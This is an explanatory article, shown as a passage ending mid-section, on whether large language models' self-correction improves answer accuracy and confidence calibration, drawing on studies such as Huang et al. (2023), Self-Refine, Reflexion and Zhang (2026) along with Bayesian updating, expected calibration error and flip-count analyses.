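# Whether AI self-correction recalibrates confidence or replaces one confident answer with another

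## What self-correction, confidence and hindsight bias are

In research on large language models, self-correction means having a model review its answer and then answer again. It needs no new training, only another prompt or two. Most research on it has tested whether the second answer is right more often than the first. Fewer studies have examined what happens to the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer being correct.

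Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, give an example of a model replacing a right answer with a wrong one when asked to review it. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. The options were injury, small cuts, fever, competition and puncture wound. The model chose puncture wound, which the benchmark counts as right, because a thrust drives the blade through the skin and leaves a deep, narrow hole. When prompted to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," GPT-3.5 replied that fencing swords usually have blunted or protected tips (the question had specified a sharp one) and that competition fitted better. It then apologized for its earlier response and gave competition as "the correct final answer".

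In another exchange from the same appendix, GPT-3.5 corrected a wrong answer. A woman invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. Bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent guests twice and arrived at $18. After the same prompt, it returned the correct answer, $24. As in the fencing case, it admitted a mistake, gave a new argument and stated a firm result, so a reader could not tell from how sure the text sounds whether the revision had fixed an error or introduced one.

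Whether the answer improved is therefore a separate question from whether the confidence became more accurate. In an answer swap, a model changes its answer and is as confident in the new one as it was in the old, whether or not the new answer is right. Recalibration is a change in confidence that brings it closer to the actual chance of being right, and it can happen while the answer stays the same. Entrenchment is when a model keeps its answer and becomes more confident in it without new evidence. The two exchanges don't show which of these happened, because nobody asked GPT-3.5 for a probability.

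### How a model corrects itself

Self-correction is intrinsic when the model revises with no new outside information. The usual procedure has three steps: the model answers, a second prompt asks it to criticize the answer, and a third asks it to answer again in the light of the criticism. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write the loop as two formulas. For a question q and the answer a in round t,

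f(t) = LLM(q, a(t)) and a(t+1) = LLM(q, a(t), f(t)),

where f is the feedback. The same model stands on the right-hand side both times. Everything new in the second round is either an instruction or text that the model produced itself.

Researchers handle the last step differently, and the choice can decide the result. Some protocols ask the model for a fresh answer. Others ask for a verdict of "keep" or "change" and replace the answer only on "change". Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, checked the records of one keep-or-change run, in which the open model OLMo-3-7B had 533 of 1,319 school arithmetic problems right both before and after review. The model had explicitly written "keep" 869 times, and the program had kept the answer by default in another 432 cases, so the rule explains much of why the score did not change. Grading can also mislead. *The Calibration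 Floor* (2026) warns that many apparent corrections only fix the format, so that the grading program can read the second answer when it could not properly read the first.

Unlike unaided self-correction, correction with outside help gives the model evidence it did not have, such as a failed test, a search result or a document. A grader's verdict is also new evidence, though it is easier to overlook. If an experimenter checks each answer against the key and stops the loop as soon as the answer is right, the model reviews only wrong answers, so review can raise the score but never lower it.

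*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), an early study of self-correction, had one model draft, criticize and redraft for up to four rounds, with all earlier drafts and criticisms kept in the prompt. It reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, including dialogue, sentiment rewriting and code, but at most 0.2 points in mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so it seldom had anything to act on. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose above five points.

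In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built a larger loop for agents, which are models that act over many steps. One component acts, another scores the attempt, and a third turns the score into written advice, which goes into a small memory for the next attempt. In a text-based household game, the score came from a hand-written rule or a model's judgment. In programming, it came from tests, some of which the model wrote itself. For questions about Wikipedia articles, it came from matching the answer against the correct one. That last experiment shows what a model can do once it learns that it has failed, but this is not intrinsic self-correction.

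Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who named the intrinsic setting, reran such experiments later in 2023. They reproduced the gains when the correction process used the answer key. Without it, the gains vanished and accuracy mostly fell. They also objected to the prompts used for some first drafts. One Self-Refine task asked for text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the opening prompt did not clearly require all of them, and the model learned of this requirement only from the feedback. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the opening prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%. They concluded that models of the time could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

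The "yet" in their title limits the claim to models of the time, and the ones they tested are now more than three years old. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports gains on the tasks it covers, most consistently where an answer is easy to verify. *The Calibration Floor* describes the self-correction loop as a standard way to use models. People now run it routinely, so it matters in practice how confident a model is afterwards.

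### How researchers read confidence from a model

There are four common ways to measure a model's confidence. The simplest, called verbalized confidence, is to ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct, which it might give as "80%". This works with any model, including those whose inner workings outsiders can't see. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier evaluations, which found that the stated probabilities are too high and vary a lot with the prompt, and that no way of asking is best in all settings.

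Token-probability confidence is measured from the probabilities a language model computes as it writes, without asking the model how confident it is. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, its confidence in option E is the probability it assigns to the letter E. For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that an answer doesn't score low just because it is long.

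However, the number depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The mean score was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence figure. This complicates research on self-correction, because a revised answer follows a critique and a first answer does not. Some of any change in token probability between rounds may therefore come from the different preceding text rather than from a new assessment.

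Another method is to show a model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced this as P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The prompt gives the question, a proposed answer, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False"; P(True) is the probability the model assigns to A. Their largest model's values were reasonably calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but poorly calibrated and clustered near 50% when it didn't. They also found that models had more trouble judging their own answers, as self-correction requires, than judging answers people had written, perhaps because a model's own errors are the ones it rates as plausible.

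The last method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and take the share of replies that agree as the confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares this with the other self-assessments on 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for verbalized confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, those differences could easily be noise, and none of the three was good enough to use alone for deciding when the model should decline to answer. On competition mathematics, the model produced a readable figure for verbalized confidence in only 3 of 50 cases.

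### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right: of the answers given at 80%, about 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

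ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Take an invented model that answers 20 questions.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.10 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.15. Confidence was higher than accuracy in the top row and lower in the bottom row, and these errors do not cancel because the formula takes absolute values. Comparing average confidence (70%) with overall accuracy (65%) would have given a gap of only 0.05. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of answers, so ECE figures from different papers are not strictly comparable.

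Calibration is different from both accuracy and the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. If the invented model gave 65% to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but it would still get 7 of the 20 questions wrong, and its confidence wouldn't distinguish them from the 13 it got right. Researchers usually measure ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1, so the model in the table, at about 0.55, ranks its answers barely better than chance. A model that gave 99% to each of its 13 right answers and 95% to each of its 7 wrong ones would have an AUROC of 1 but an ECE of about 0.33, because its confidence would be far higher than its 65% accuracy.

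Self-correction can improve a model's calibration scores without changing its confidence. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gives the same confidence q to every answer and has accuracy a. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is |a − q|. If the model is overconfident, this equals q − a, which shrinks as accuracy rises. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), also falls as accuracy rises, as long as q is above one half. Yang and colleagues raise the point about comparisons between models, but the arithmetic also applies to one model before and after a revision. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to all 20 of its answers both before and after a review that raises the number right from 13 to 16. The ECE drops from 0.25 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.29 to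 0.17.

A lower ECE after review is therefore weak evidence of recalibration unless accuracy stayed about the same. One remedy Yang and colleagues use when comparing two models is to include only the questions that both got right or both got wrong. The equivalent for a revision would be to include only the questions whose correctness did not change. This isolates the change in confidence but leaves out the answers that flipped between right and wrong, which are often the most interesting.

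### Hindsight bias and creeping determinism

Hindsight bias is people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who in August 2008 puts Barack Obama's chance of winning the presidency at 60%. After Obama wins in November, the voter concludes that his chance in August must have been at least 80%. An older term from the same research is "creeping determinism", which Fischhoff (2003) coined in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, for the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. He contrasted this unnoticed tendency with philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen. Subjects who were told how a historical episode ended rated that ending as more likely than did subjects who read the same account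 without the ending. Knowing the ending also changed which facts in the account they thought had mattered.

Self-correction can resemble hindsight bias. In both, a person or model reviews old material with a conclusion already in mind, and the material may then seem to have pointed there all along. The fencing exchange is a partial example. The model's first answer didn't use the fact that sporting swords are blunted. By the time the model had settled on competition, its whole argument rested on that fact, even though the wording of the question counted against it.

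But the comparison is loose on a central point, because Fischhoff's subjects and the voter learned an outcome, and a model doing intrinsic self-correction does not. It has only its earlier answer and its own critique, neither of which establishes what turned out to be true. A loop with a grader, like the Wikipedia experiment in *Reflexion*, is closer to the human studies in this respect. The task also differs. Roese and Vohs stress that using an outcome to guide present and future decisions is ordinary learning, and that the error lies in projecting it back onto what someone could have known earlier. A model prompted to check an answer has to give its best judgment now, not recall how likely the answer seemed before. Higher confidence after review is thus not hindsight bias by definition, and whether it is an error depends on what information the review gave the model.

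## What a revision should do to confidence, in theory

A model can gain information by reviewing its own answer, even without outside input, because the review may catch a mistake that the first pass missed. The usual standard for how far its confidence should then move is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

A model answers 100 questions and gives each answer 90% confidence. Seventy of the answers are right. The model then reviews them and changes 25: 8 go from right to wrong, 12 from wrong to right, and 5 from one wrong answer to another.

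| First answer | Kept | Changed to a right answer | Changed to a wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 62 | – | 8 | 70 |
| Wrong | 13 | 12 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 12 | 13 | 100 |

Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, but it is much higher for the answers the model kept than for those it changed. The model kept 75 answers, of which 62 are right (about 83%), and changed 25, of which 12 are right (48%).

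### Bayes' rule for one answer

Call the confidence in the first answer p0 before the review and p1 after it. If the review produces some finding F, then

p1 = p0 × P(F | right) / [p0 × P(F | right) + (1 − p0) × P(F | wrong)].

Here P(F | right) is the probability of that finding if the first answer is right, and P(F | wrong) is its probability if the answer is wrong. Only their ratio matters, so approval from a critic that approves almost everything is weak evidence. In *Self-Refine*, ChatGPT approved 94% of the mathematics answers, so its approval could justify raising a confidence of 70% to 74% at most.

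In the example, the decision to keep or change an answer is itself a finding. The model changed 8 of its 70 right answers (11%) but 17 of its 30 wrong ones (57%). Someone who knew these rates, and who started from the true accuracy of 70%, would give a first answer that the model had abandoned a probability of

0.70 × 0.114 / (0.70 × 0.114 + 0.30 × 0.567) = 0.32,

and would give a kept answer 0.83. A rise in confidence in an unchanged answer is therefore not always entrenchment. Surviving a review is evidence for an answer if the review unsettles wrong answers more often than right ones.

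The starting confidence matters as much as the evidence. With the same rates, a model that starts from its stated 90% arrives at 95% for the answers it keeps, but only 83% of them are right. The model is overconfident even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly, because the error in its starting confidence carries over into the result. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to define an ideal observer, and applies it to the first answer even when the model later drops that answer.

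### Why confidence should not drift

Before the review, the model does not know which answers it will change. The two later probabilities, weighted by how often each occurs, average 0.75 × 0.827 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.70, which is exactly the starting value. This does not depend on the numbers chosen. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives the general result in three lines, ending with

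p0 = P(right | F) × P(F) + P(right | not F) × P(not F).

The right-hand side is the average of the possible later confidences, so the expected later confidence equals the present one (E[p1] = p0). Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the property to language models and defines "belief entrenchment" as belief updates that can be predicted from the earlier belief.

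Rereading does not change how many of a model's first answers are right. If the model's average confidence in those answers rises from 70% to 80% whenever it rereads them, at most one of the two figures can match their accuracy, so the model is miscalibrated before the review, after it, or both.

An experimenter cannot tell which from the rule alone. If the model in the example recalibrated perfectly, its average confidence in its first answers would fall from 90% to 70%. That breaks the rule, but only because the original 90% was wrong. If the model instead kept every answer and confidence figure the same, it would satisfy the rule but remain 20 points overconfident. The experimenter has to know which answers are right to distinguish these cases.

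Demski (2019) points out in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* that you can sometimes predict which way your confidence will move, because the rule concerns the size of changes as well as their direction. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, give the example of an analyst considering whether a process with two outcomes, success and failure, is a fair coin or has some unknown bias. After five successes in a row, the probability of bias is 0.84. A sixth success has a probability of about 0.80 and would raise that figure by 0.06, while a failure has a probability of about 0.20 and would lower it by 0.24. The analyst can expect a rise four times out of five, yet the average change is zero. A model that usually becomes slightly more confident on review is behaving properly, provided that it occasionally becomes much less confident.

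The rule also applies only to a fixed proposition, such as "the first answer is right", so it excludes "the answer held at the end is right", which refers to a different answer if the model changes its answer. In the example, a well-calibrated model's average confidence in its current answer would rise from 70% to 74%. The extra four points come from the 25 changed answers, where the model replaced first answers that had a 32% chance of being right with ones that had a 48% chance.

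Review can be worthwhile, even though nobody should expect it to favour any particular answer, because relevant evidence should on average raise the probability one gives to whichever hypothesis is true. *The principle of predicted improvement* (Fernandez, 2019) presents this as a theorem, proved by Mark Sellke. In the example, the average probability a calibrated reviewer gives to the truth about a first answer (that it is right, or that it is wrong) rises from 0.58 to 0.68.

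### Movement and uncertainty

An average change of zero can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose that when a model rereads its answers, its confidence rises to 80% in those it had held at 70%, and falls to 20% in those it had held at 30%, on questions with many options. With equal numbers of each, the average change is zero, even though the model has exaggerated its initial confidence or doubt about every answer.

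Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give another test of whether revisions are Bayesian. They measure movement as the squared change in confidence, (p1 − p0)², and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty. On average, then, someone who keeps making large revisions should be becoming much less uncertain, and reaching certainty should take a fair amount of movement.

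If an answer has p0 = 0.7 and a grader then reveals whether it is right, confidence goes to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 0 with probability 0.3. Expected movement is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to zero. For the exaggerating model, movement is 0.01 but uncertainty falls by 0.05, so the model has become more certain than its movement can account for.

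The movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p0 − 1)(p0 − p1), which averages zero because E[p1] = p0. When p0 = 0.5, this expression is zero whatever p1 is, so the test cannot detect any error in updating from an even chance.

Movement and uncertainty reduction are also useful separately, because together they distinguish swapping answers from recalibrating. Suppose the model in the 100-answer example swaps answers, putting 90% on each replacement and leaving 10% for the first answer it abandoned. Average movement is 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.16, and uncertainty about the first answers stays at 0.09, because the model is now as sure that the abandoned answers are wrong as it was that they were right. If the model instead recalibrates to 83% and 32%, movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by the same 0.16, again because the initial 90% was too high. But uncertainty rises from 0.09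 to 0.16, so the model has become less sure, as it should.

Augenblick and Rabin show that, in simple models of updating, people who overreact to new signals move their beliefs too much and people who underreact move them too little. Strong confirmation bias, which they model as giving one's prior belief too much weight, also produces too little movement. When they applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events, movement was on average 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. Random measurement error also inflates movement, though only modestly when the error is small. Such error is a concern with language models because their stated confidence varies with the wording of the prompt.

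### Can a model learn by thinking?

One objection to applying this to self-correction is that Bayes' rule in its textbook form describes a reasoner that has already worked out everything its information implies. Metodiev and colleagues argue that for such a reasoner, contemplating possible future results should leave belief unchanged. But a language model has limited computation, and GPT-3.5 was right to change its answer to the gift-bag problem even though it had no new facts.

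The objection is sound, and it justifies a change in confidence, but not in a direction that one could have predicted on average. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference with a sum. The task is to add up the sixth digit after the decimal point of the square root of each whole number from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Working out that the first digit is 5 moves the estimate to 90.5. The second is 4, which moves it back to 90, and after all twenty the total is 78. Every step is informative, even though it is pure computation. But there was no reason at the start to expect a total below 90 rather than above it. If there had been, the initial estimate should have been lower.

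*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) puts the same idea in terms of a market. A statement's probability is the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. If thinking reliably pushed the price from 70 to 80 cents, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying before the thinking and selling after it. A reasoner is called a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from it. The longer treatment, *Logical Induction* (2016), includes the theorem "No Expected Net Update", which shows that such a reasoner's current probability for a statement comes to match its current expectation of its later probability.

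These results apply less strongly to actual models than they may seem to. The guarantees for logical inductors hold only in the long run, so a reasoner's beliefs could be completely ruined on the 23rd day and it would still qualify as a logical inductor. A reasoner with limited computation also can't always remove its predictable errors. Christiano and colleagues prove that, in one estimation problem, doing so with a linear formula is computationally intractable in general. But a steady rise in confidence on rereading is about the simplest predictable error a reasoner could have. Anyone with a record of past reviews could measure the average rise and subtract it, so limited computation is a poor excuse for it.

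### How to tell the outcomes apart

For the same answers in the 100-answer example, the model could report very different confidence after its review. Each row of the table shows one possible set of reports.

| Pattern | Confidence in the 75 kept answers (83% right) | Confidence in the 25 changed answers (48% right) | ECE after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | 83% | 48% | about 0 |
| Answer swap | 90% | 90% | 0.16 |
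| Entrenchment | 97% | 48% | 0.11 |
| Overcorrection | 60% | 20% | 0.24 |

Recalibration need not be perfect. Reports of 86% and 65% would also count, because both are closer than 90% was to the accuracy of the answers they describe. In the answer-swap row, the model has replaced a quarter of its answers and reports the same confidence in the replacements, although fewer than half are right. Its ECE still improved from 0.20 to 0.16, but only because accuracy rose.

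The total is even more misleading in the entrenchment row. ECE has nearly halved because the model's confidence in the changed answers is accurate, but its overconfidence in the kept answers has doubled from 7 points to 14. A model can also do both at once, reporting 97% on the answers it kept and 90% on those it changed. A model that gave 74% to everything would have an ECE of zero, even though its confidence would be 9 points too low on the kept answers and 26 points too high on the changed ones. Experimenters therefore need to report kept and changed answers separately.

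In the table, overcorrection means that the model's confidence has dropped further than the accuracy of its answers warrants. A model can also overcorrect by changing its answers more readily than its evidence justifies. Here the changes helped on average, since 12 of the 25 new answers are right and only 8 of the answers they replaced were. If 8 of the new answers were right and 12 of the old ones had been, the model would have overcorrected in this second sense.

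Rationalization is not in the table because it concerns where the reasons came from. Two models could give the same answers with the same confidence, and both belong in the recalibration row, even though one changes its answer because it finds an error and the other settles on a new answer before writing a critique to justify it. Counting right answers or averaging confidence cannot distinguish them. An experimenter would have to intervene, for instance by altering the critique to see whether the answer changes, or look for signs inside the model that it had settled on the answer before it wrote the reasons.

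Even reasons of this sort can contain evidence. Demski discusses a "clever arguer" who writes the conclusion first and then collects arguments for it. He points out that a valid mathematical proof is still a proof no matter who looked for it. For weaker arguments, he recommends estimating how convincing a case such an arguer could be expected to make, and updating only on the difference between that and the actual case. By this standard, a fluent critique should move confidence very little if the model could have written an equally fluent one for the opposite conclusion.

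### When review raises accuracy

Whether the answers improve depends on three numbers: the initial accuracy, the harm rate and the recovery rate. As Zhang defines them, the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that review turns wrong, and the recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it turns right. Out of N answers with initial accuracy a, aN are right and review breaks a fraction h of them. The other (1 − a)N are wrong and review repairs a fraction r. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by N gives

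accuracy change = (1 − a) × r − a × h.

In the example, the harm rate is 8/70, or 11.4%, and the recovery rate is 12/30, or 40%. The change in accuracy is 0.30 × 0.40 − 0.70 × 0.114 = 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, which matches the four points already counted. The formula leaves out the five answers that went from wrong to wrong, although they still affect how much confidence the changed answers deserve.

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already derived an equivalent formula using the share of right answers a model keeps, which is one minus the harm rate. They call this share the "confidence level", but it doesn't involve any probability reported by the model.

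The formula shows why a strong model has little to gain. If a model that starts at 95% accuracy gets the same review, a 40% recovery rate fixes 2 of the 5 wrong answers in every 100, while an 11.4% harm rate breaks almost 11 of the 95 right ones. Accuracy falls by about nine points. With a harm rate of 1%, accuracy would instead rise by about one point, and any rate above 2.1% produces a loss. Even a flawless review could add no more than five points. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers on a set of school arithmetic problems, but its accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

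Repeating the review does not avoid this. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to many rounds by treating both rates as constant. Gains and losses then balance when accuracy reaches r / (r + h), which is about 78% in the example. A model starting at 70% would climb to 74%, then to 76%, and level off just below 78%, while one starting at 95% would fall towards the same figure. Assuming constant rates may overstate how much later rounds correct, though. If the first review fixes the easy mistakes, the remaining ones are harder to fix, and the recovery rate should fall.

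## Counting which answers change and whether the changes help

The best-known scores from before and after models review their answers come from Huang and colleagues, who in 2023 tested four models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The figures are percentages of right answers.

| Model | GSM8K, first answer | After one review | After two | CommonSenseQA, first answer | After one review | After two |
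|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every model finished with a lower score than it started with. Some of the losses are too small to mean much. All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per benchmark, so GPT-4 Turbo's final loss in arithmetic was only three questions. But GPT-3.5 answered 1,221 questions on CommonSenseQA, and its score halved. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look somewhat relevant, so a prompt to find problems can push the model towards one of them. When they used the answer key to stop self-correction once an answer was right, GPT-3.5's score rose to 89.7%.

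Comparing a revised answer with a single first answer also makes review look more effective than it is, because one round takes three calls to the model. Huang and colleagues asked an earlier version of GPT-3.5 each arithmetic problem three times and took the most common answer. That alone raised its score from 76.7% to 82.5%.

### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang and colleagues applied their split between kept and repaired answers to eleven models. They asked the question again instead of asking for criticism. The results were better than Huang's. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 33 model-benchmark pairings in their main results, fell in seven and stayed level in two. Three of the seven falls were for GPT-4 Turbo.

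Most of the models kept nearly all their right answers and corrected few of their wrong ones. On GSM8K, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B kept 99.9% of its right answers and corrected 7.5% of its wrong ones. Meta's Llama3-8B changed its answers more often, keeping 91.7% of the right ones and correcting 44.9% of the wrong ones, and its overall accuracy rose seven points.

The wording of the prompt affects how many right answers a model keeps and how many wrong ones it corrects. When Yang and colleagues simply asked Llama3-8B again, it kept 91% of its right answers and corrected 29% of its wrong ones, averaged over three benchmarks. It kept 96% and corrected 15% with a prompt stressing confidence, and kept 68% and corrected 49% with one calling for criticism. Worked examples in the prompt produced the same trade-off.

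The critical prompt did the most damage on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The model kept only 54.6% of its right answers, which by the formula in the previous section lowers accuracy from 62.3% to about 57%. Changing a wrong answer to a yes/no question always repairs it, so the repair rate is also the share of wrong answers the model changed. It changed 62% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right ones, which is not much better than picking answers to change at random.

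### Twenty-nine open models

In the widest count so far, Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause. Corr2Cause asks whether a causal claim follows from statements about correlations. Some results are missing, leaving 82 settings, each a single model on a single benchmark. Review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

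Twelve of the 20 losses on BoolQ were smaller than one percentage point. At the other extreme, Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. A score that far below 50% on yes/no questions suggests that many of its revised answers were unreadable and so counted as wrong, or that it reversed its answers almost systematically. Some gains were also large, such as Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause.

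For six settings Zhang gives the full counts of flips.

| Model and benchmark | Right answers turned wrong | Wrong answers turned right | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 40 of 2,807 (1.4%) | 96 of 463 (20.7%) | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | +25.5 |
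| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 50 of 1,496 (3.3%) | 301 of 750 (40.1%) | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 49 of 1,441 (3.4%) | 213 of 805 (26.5%) | +7.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K even though it overturned almost a fifth of its right answers. It had few right answers to lose, because it started at only 17.4%. That starting score is suspiciously low. Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% on the same benchmark for the older Llama3-8B, and 91.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, which starts at 21.7% in Zhang's results. Something in Zhang's first round, perhaps too little room for working, seems to have held many of the models far below their usual level. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model properly attempting some questions only on its second try.

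The Llama-3.1-70B row is more directly relevant to confidence. This model was over six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so reviewing its answers gave it some information about which were wrong. Accuracy still fell because 89% of its first answers were right, so most of the answers that flipped (159 of 281, or 57%) had been right. On those questions, the model would have done best to keep its first answer and become much less sure of it, but it overcorrected by replacing it.

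Flip counts can show this kind of overcorrection, but they can't show what happened to the model's confidence. The table row would be the same whether the model was as confident in the 281 replacements as it had been in the answers it dropped, or was nearly undecided between the two.

Zhang also tested the effect of wording on 11 models, using BoolQ questions and holding the first answers fixed. Of the five review prompts, one was neutral, two encouraged the model to keep its answer and two encouraged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt, which told the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it, did the least harm. The more forceful prompts to switch added more harmful flips than helpful ones. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang also found that review lowered the probability of the correct label on a substantial share of the questions.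 Review can therefore harm a model's probabilities as well as its final answers, but this result does not show whether the probabilities became better or worse calibrated.

### A gate for deciding when to revise

Since some reviews help and others harm, a system might do better by revising only some answers. Zhang trained a small classifier, called a gate, to predict from the first response alone whether a review would be worthwhile. Its inputs include the length of the response, the token probabilities and whether the grading program could find a final answer. If the gate predicts no benefit, the system keeps the first answer and doesn't generate a second.

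The gate worked well for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the answers the gate selected raised it to 86.0%, with 276 repairs and 106 harmful flips. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the gate gained just 0.6 points more than revising every answer. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer gained 27.6 points, but using the gate eliminated that gain and left accuracy at 56.1%. Zhang then added a rule that chooses whether to never revise, always revise, or use the gate in each setting. The chosen policy still scored below the first answers in 10 of the 82 settings.

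Much simpler rules did about as well. A single threshold on how well the first response met the required format had a median gain of 0.6 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on Corr2Cause, compared with 0.1 and 0.3 for the full gate. The two sets of runs differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but they are weak evidence that some of what the gate predicts is formatting problems rather than faulty reasoning.

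Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the saved records do not establish for every result that the questions used to train the gate were different from those used to score it. Only two settings, both on GSM8K, have complete paired records from which Zhang could recompute the flips. One is the OLMo-3-7B run described earlier. In the other, Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 answers and broke 31, but about half of its first reasoning traces hit the length limit before they were complete. The results for Llama-3.1-70B on GSM8K also conflict, for unexplained reasons. Its accuracy rises from 35.5% to 36.1% in the main results but drops from about 35.5% to 8.3% in a separate set of diagnostic runs. The figures for individual models are therefore less secure than the general finding that review can help or hurt, which does not depend on any one of them.

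### Repairs to the format

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang measure how much apparent self-correction is only the format repair mentioned earlier. Grading programs usually mark an unreadable answer wrong, so the score can rise just because a model that ran out of space the first time gets a second chance to state its answer.

They split the change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = content change + format recovery − format loss.

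The content change covers only questions where the program could read both answers. It is the share of all questions that went from wrong to right, minus the share that went from right to wrong. Format recovery is the share where the first answer was unreadable and the second was readable and right. Format loss is the share where the first answer was right and the second was unreadable. If both answers are unreadable, the question counts as wrong both times and contributes nothing. The content change plus format recovery minus format loss always equals the total change.

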